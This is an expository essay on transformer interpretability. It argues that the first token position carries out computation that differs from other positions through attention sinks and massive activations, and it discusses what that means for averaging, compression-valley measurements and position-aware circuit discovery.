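1. Every position uses the same weights.
2. Every position receives the same kind of input.
3. Therefore, every position runs the same circuit.

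### Where the claim comes from

Olah and colleagues write that shifting a convolutional network's input image is equivalent to shifting the neurons in its hidden layers, "ignoring pooling, striding, etc".

Elhage and colleagues extend the idea to transformers. They write an operation that treats each position separately as $\mathrm{Id} \otimes W$, where $\mathrm{Id}$ means that nothing moves between positions and $W$ is the matrix applied at each one. If $x$ stands for some activations before an attention block and $y$ for activations after it, the connection between them at position $i$ is

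$$y_i = W_{\mathrm{Id}}\,x_i + \sum_h \sum_{j \le i} \alpha^h_{ij}\, W_h\, x_j$$

Here $W_{\mathrm{Id}}$ is the direct route through the residual stream, and $W_h$ is the route through head $h$. A convolution has the same form, but with one matrix for each offset (such as "one place to the left") instead of one for each head. Elhage and colleagues describe attention as a convolution with "dynamic, soft, possibly semantic positions". They hoped this structure would make transformers easier to analyse, as it had done for image networks.

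The matrices in this formula are the same at every position, but the attention weights $\alpha^h_{ij}$ depend on the input. Elhage and colleagues therefore claim only that the matrices repeat. Haklay and colleagues found that automatic methods for finding circuits are built on a stronger assumption, that a component does the same thing at every position.

### Whether every position uses the same weights

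In a model with rotary encodings, the first premise is exactly true. One layer computes the next state of position $i$ from its current state and a list of earlier ones:

$$h_i^{(\ell+1)} = F_\ell\big(h_i^{(\ell)};\; h_{i-1}^{(\ell)},\, h_{i-2}^{(\ell)},\, \ldots,\, h_0^{(\ell)}\big)$$

The function $F_\ell$ differs between layers but not between positions. A token's place in the list gives its distance from position $i$, which is all that rotary encodings need.

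Learned positional embeddings are a model's only parameters that belong to particular positions. Elhage and colleagues write them as a matrix $W_P$ with one column per position. The smallest GPT-2 model has 1,024 such columns with 768 entries each, or about 0.6% of its 124 million parameters. Yet Ran-Milo and colleagues reported that replacing only the column for position 0 reduced the attention sink to 3% of its normal strength.

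### Whether every position receives the same kind of input

The second premise fails at the start of the text. The list of earlier states has 500 entries at position 500, one at position 1 and none at position 0. The difference between positions 500 and 501 hardly matters, but having no earlier states changes what a head can do.

A previous-token head doesn't do the same thing at every position. It normally attends to the token just before the current one, but at position 0 there is no previous token, so it attends to the current one instead. A zero-padded convolution would return zero there.

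The substitution can cause errors in later layers. Elhage and colleagues found that small models combine a previous-token head with induction heads, which find an earlier copy of the current token and predict the token that followed it. Suppose a text starts with "cat sat" and "cat" appears again later. The previous-token head has marked "sat" as preceded by "cat", so an induction head at the second "cat" attends to "sat" and predicts it. But in an idealised version of this circuit, the previous-token head has also marked the first "cat" as preceded by "cat", so the induction head splits its attention, and so its prediction, between "sat" and "cat". Starting every text with a BOS token avoids the error, because that token doesn't appear again.

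The second premise holds in a text that repeats one token, because every position receives copies of the same vector. So does the conclusion: *It's Not RoPE that Creates Sinks* reports massive activations at every position of such a text in Llama-3.2-3B. The inference is therefore sound, and the conclusion fails in ordinary text because the second premise is false there.

A different input doesn't force a position to serve a different function. In gated models, position 0 also attends only to itself, yet these models have almost no attention sinks.

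### The defence that one function covers both cases

A defender of the replication claim can reply that the special treatment of position 0 is a conditional branch in a single function. If a token's early attention output is unmixed, a feed-forward block amplifies that output. Otherwise, the token is processed as usual. Both branches exist at every position, but ordinary text seldom triggers the amplifying branch after the start.

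Most models seem to recognise the first token by the fact that it can attend only to itself. Forcing an ordinary token in the middle of a text to attend only to itself turned it into a sink in most models, even when the intervention covered only the first three layers. The token would not have become a sink if the models had recognised position 0 by an absolute index.

The reply makes the claim much weaker. Any network with shared weights applies the same function at every position, whatever it does at each one, so the weaker claim adds little to the first premise. It also loses the practical benefit of the replication claim, which was that researchers could study a circuit at one convenient position. Someone who studied only position 500 would see the amplifying feed-forward units stay almost inactive and could easily conclude that they did nothing.

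The replication claim can therefore mean three things, and the evidence supports them to different degrees.

| Version of the claim | Llama models | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Every position has the same weights | True | True except for positional embeddings |
| The same function is available at every position | True | True if the positional embedding counts as input |
| Every position carries out the same computation | False | False |

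The version in the last row also fails in the middle of a text, because what a head does depends on the content. For example, an induction head can copy a token at one position and do nothing at the next. Position 0 is distinctive because its computation differs from that at other positions for almost any token placed there.

### Texts with no beginning, or with several

In a text that extended infinitely far into the past, every token would have infinitely many predecessors, so the second premise would be true everywhere. If the model used rotary encodings, shifting the text would shift every internal state and change nothing else, as in a convolution on an image without borders.

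Such a text couldn't have one sink that works for every query. To get half of a head's attention, a sink must score $\ln n$ higher than $n$ other tokens with equal scores. That margin is 6.9 for 1,000 tokens and 13.8 for a million, and no finite margin is enough for infinitely many. Heads would have to give no attention to distant tokens, and they would need either nearby sinks, such as periods, or gates that switch them off.

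A sliding window drops the first token from the cache, but the oldest remaining token doesn't take over as the sink. The model computed that token's key and value when the token could still attend to earlier ones, so it was never limited to attending to itself. Xiao and colleagues attribute the resulting failure to the softmax denominator, which loses a large part of its total when the window drops the first tokens.

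If the model recomputes the whole window from scratch at each step, the oldest token attends only to itself in every layer and can become a new sink. The weights and visible tokens are the same with or without recomputation, so the difference comes entirely from what the oldest token could attend to when the model processed it. StreamingLLM can keep the first few tokens, whatever they are, because at least one of them is almost always in the sink state.

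OpenAI's gpt-oss models use windowed attention in some layers and full attention in the others. In *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) found that the share of heads with a sink at the BOS token rises and falls from layer to layer in gpt-oss-20b. They suggest this happens because heads in the windowed layers often can't attend to the BOS token, while those in the next full-attention layer can. They also found massive activations in this model, although every head has its own learned sink score. That score has no value vector, so they suspect the model still uses the BOS token to add a constant.

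Training often packs two documents into one sequence, and whether the second document has a beginning of its own depends on the mask.

| Mask | What the second document's first token can attend to | Positions with self-only attention |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary causal mask | Itself and the whole first document | Start of the sequence |
| Documents kept separate | Only itself | Start of each document |
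| Documents kept separate, shared BOS token | Itself and the BOS token | The shared BOS token |

The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes the arrangement in the second row. Beam's developers pack documents into sequences of 16,000 tokens, restrict attention to each token's own document and restart the position count at every document boundary. Barbero and colleagues used the arrangement in the last row for models with a BOS token fixed at position 0, so that tokens in every document could attend to it.

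When the attention mask keeps documents fully separate, the second document has exactly the same internal states as it would on its own, even if it starts at place 700 of the sequence instead of place 0. In that sense a transformer is translation equivariant, as long as the beginning moves with the text. "Position 0" therefore means the start of what a token can attend to, regardless of where that start is in the computer's memory.

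Peng and colleagues repeated a text's first token up to eight times in a row and measured the loss on the rest of the text.

| Model | BOS once | BOS eight times | First word once, no BOS | First word eight times, no BOS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1-8B | 2.66 | 2.93 | 2.79 | 2.90 |
| Llama 3.2-1B | 3.22 | 3.92 | 3.32 | 3.66 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 2.44 | 2.91 | 2.39 | 2.44 |

None of the repeated tokens can mix in content from a different token, so all eight should reach the sink state. One plausible reason for the higher loss is that eight equal sinks take more attention than one. A relevant token with the same score as each sink gets 50% of the attention when there is one sink but only 11% when there are eight, so heads become harder to activate. This explanation fits the small change in Mistral without a BOS token, where position 0 has almost no sink to repeat. It doesn't explain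 why, in the Llama models, repeating the BOS token does more harm than repeating a word.

### Why a circuit at one position is incomplete

In a text of 1,000 tokens, the other 999 positions depend on position 0, so it is more than a minor exception, even though it accounts for only one in a thousand head computations.

When an induction head at position 500 finds no earlier copy of the current token, it attends to the first token and does nothing, according to Elhage and colleagues. This works only if earlier layers have already turned position 0 into a sink, so a diagram of the computation at position 500 alone would not show why the head is inactive. The head can follow the same rule at every later position only because the model computes something different at position 0.

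Attention moves information between positions, so some dependence between them is normal. An induction head uses information that a previous-token head has written at another position, and in the averaging model from *Attention Sinks*, the second layer relies on a tag that tokens received from a separator. The first-token sink is unusual because so many heads and queries rely on the same position.

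### How one position distorts averages

Many analyses pool the residual stream over all positions, and a single sink token can then determine the result. Suppose that a text has 64 tokens, and that the vector at position 0 has a norm of 1,000 while the others have a norm of 10. The share of position 0 in the summed squares is

$$\frac{1000^2}{1000^2 + 63 \times 10^2} = \frac{1{,}000{,}000}{1{,}006{,}300} \approx 99.4\%$$

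A method that reproduced the vector at position 0 and returned zero for the other 63 positions would therefore account for 99.4% of the total, but we would learn nothing from it about how the model processes the text.

Averages of the vectors themselves have the same problem. If the other 63 vectors point in random directions, they mostly cancel and contribute a vector of length about 1.2 to the average. The vector at position 0 contributes one of length 1,000 / 64 ≈ 15.6. In a model where the vector at position 0 is always the same, the averages for two unrelated texts would have a cosine similarity of about 0.99.

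The distortion shrinks in longer texts, and it disappears when RMSNorm gives every vector the same length (leaving its learned scales aside).

| Tokens in the text | Share of position 0 in the residual stream | Share after RMSNorm |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | 99.4% | 1.6% |
| 1,024 | 90.7% | 0.1% |
| 8,192 | 55.0% | 0.01% |

The model's own blocks read the normalised vectors, so this imbalance misleads researchers more than it affects the model.

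### The compression valley

The same arithmetic explains a pattern called the compression valley. Researchers had noticed that in the middle layers of language models, the vectors for a text seem to collapse onto very few directions and spread out again towards the end. The usual measure starts from the matrix $X$, which has one row per token. If $\sigma_1, \sigma_2, \ldots$ are its singular values, from largest to smallest, then

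$$p_j = \frac{\sigma_j^2}{\sum_k \sigma_k^2}, \qquad H = -\sum_j p_j \log p_j$$

The entropy $H$ is zero when all rows lie along one direction. With base-2 logarithms, it is 6 bits when 64 directions are equally strong.

Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues prove that one long vector is enough to make the entropy low. Let $M$ be the squared norm of the first token's vector $x_0$, and $R$ the sum of the squared norms of all the others. The proof has three steps:

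1. The square of the largest singular value is the largest total that the rows can reach when projected onto a single direction and squared.
2. Projected onto the direction of $x_0$, the first row alone contributes $M$, so $\sigma_1^2 \ge M$.
3. The squares of all the singular values add up to $M + R$.

With $c = M/R$, it follows that

$$p_1 \ge \frac{M}{M+R} = \frac{c}{c+1}$$

In the example with 64 tokens, $c$ is about 159 and $p_1$ is at least 99.4%. Even if the remaining 0.6% is spread evenly over 63 directions, the entropy is at most 0.09 bits.

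In the middle layers of Pythia 410M, the measured values nearly equal the theorem's bounds. Across six models, layer-to-layer changes in the BOS token's norm had a correlation of −0.9 with changes in entropy and 0.58 with changes in the sink rate one layer later. When Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues removed the first feed-forward block's output at the BOS token in LLaMA3 8B, entropy stayed at 0.4 to 0.5 bits instead of dropping to 0.02, and the sink rate fell from at least 0.85 to zero. In some other models, however, sinks persisted when the compression disappeared, which fits the earlier evidence that sinks don't always need massive activations.

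In Gemma 7B, all token vectors start out long, and early layers shorten every one except the BOS token's. This produces the same imbalance between the BOS token and the rest, but the step that creates it takes place at the ordinary positions.

Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues conclude that language models work in three phases: they mix information in early layers, compress it in the middle and refine it at the end. They link the middle phase to tasks such as text classification, where vectors taken from 25% to 75% of the way through the network work best. The theorem doesn't support a conclusion this strong. It doesn't constrain the other 63 vectors, which could all be perpendicular to one another while the entropy stayed below 0.1 bits. A low entropy shows that one token's vector is very long, but not that the model has compressed its information about the text. Calculating the entropy without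 position 0 would be a better test of compression.

The answer can affect which layers researchers use for features. *Cross-Species Antimicrobial Resistance Prediction from Genomic Foundation Models* (2026) describes the same surge at the first token in Evo, a model of DNA sequences. The surge starts at layer 11, which is partly why the study used features from layer 10. If one token causes most of the compression, leaving it out might make later layers usable too.

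### Leaving out the first position or treating it as inactivity

The simplest remedy is to exclude position 0 from averages. This is safe for statistics computed after the model has run, but removing the token from the model's cache can severely degrade its output. Excluding only position 0 isn't always enough, because if a period in the same text also has a norm of 1,000, it makes up 99.4% of the remaining summed squares. Filtering tokens by their norm would exclude both tokens.

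Plots of attention need a different correction. Elhage and colleagues multiply each attention weight by the length of the value vector it applies to, which shows how much each position contributes. If a head gives 95% of its attention to a sink with a value vector of length 0.05, and 5% to a token with one of length 1, the products are 0.048 and 0.05, so the second token supplies about half of what the head moves. This is safer than treating all attention to position 0 as inactivity, because some sinks have long value vectors.

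### Position-aware circuit discovery

Haklay and colleagues changed the search for circuits itself. They started from edge attribution patching, which approximates the effect of replacing the value on a single connection, or edge, with its value from another prompt:

$$\text{score} \approx (z_u^* - z_u) \cdot \nabla_v M$$

Here $z_u$ is the output of component $u$ on the original prompt, $z_u^*$ is its output on the other prompt, and $\nabla_v M$ indicates how the measured result $M$ responds to the input of component $v$. The standard version adds up each edge's scores over all positions, which can go wrong in two ways:

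- **Cancellation:** an edge that scores +100 at one position and −98 at another has a total of 2, so it looks unimportant.
- **Overestimation:** an edge that scores 2 at each of 40 positions has a total of 80 and outranks an edge that scores 50 at the one position where it is needed.

To see how often this happens, they ranked the edges of GPT-2 small on the indirect object identification task, using one method that has the problem and one that avoids it. The table shows how much the two methods' lists of top edges differ. The figures in brackets show how much lists from the same method differ when it is run on different subsets of the data.

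| Edges in the list | Difference due to cancellation | Difference due to overestimation |
|---|---|---|
| Top 1% | 17.1% (3.9%) | 17.5% (3.6%) |
| Top 5% | 13.4% (2.4%) | 14.6% (2.1%) |
| Top 10% | 12.1% (2.3%) | 12.4% (2.2%) |

Position-aware edge attribution patching scores each edge separately at each position, and it also scores edges between positions. A head's output at position $t$ depends on the query at $t$ and on the keys and values at every position it can attend to. The method replaces one of these vectors at a time, recalculates the head's output and estimates the effect on the model's final output.

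When prompts differ in length, position 5 may hold a verb in one and a name in another. Haklay and colleagues solve this problem with schemas, which divide prompts into labelled spans. "War" and "Black Plague" can both fill the span "Subject". Schemas written by a language model worked about as well as human ones when the language model received a list of the tokens that mattered most to the model under study. Without that list, the language model put all four digits of a year into one span. Small circuits based on this schema were less faithful than those based on a schema that separated the century from the last two digits.

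The researchers judged a circuit by how often it predicts the same final token as the full model when the edges outside it carry values from other prompts. In GPT-2 small and Llama-3-8B, position-aware circuits matched the full model at much smaller sizes than circuits repeated at every position. On the task of completing a range of years, they needed orders of magnitude fewer edges.

Part of this advantage is built in, because a circuit that ignores position must include an edge at every position or at none, so it counts as larger even if the edge is needed at only one. But if the models had used the same edges at every position, choosing them separately would have gained little. The result is therefore good evidence that the models compute different things at different positions, at least on these short, templated tasks. The method also requires every prompt to have its spans in the same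 order.

Even a position-aware method can miss the first-token sink. The state at position 0 depends only on the token there, so if both prompts start with the same token, $z_u^* - z_u$ is zero for every component at that position, and every edge from it gets a score of zero. Checking the finished circuit doesn't reveal the omission, because the value swapped in at position 0 is the same as the original. To measure how much a circuit depends on the sink, researchers have to block attention to it or give it an ordinary token's value vector, as Fesser and colleagues did.
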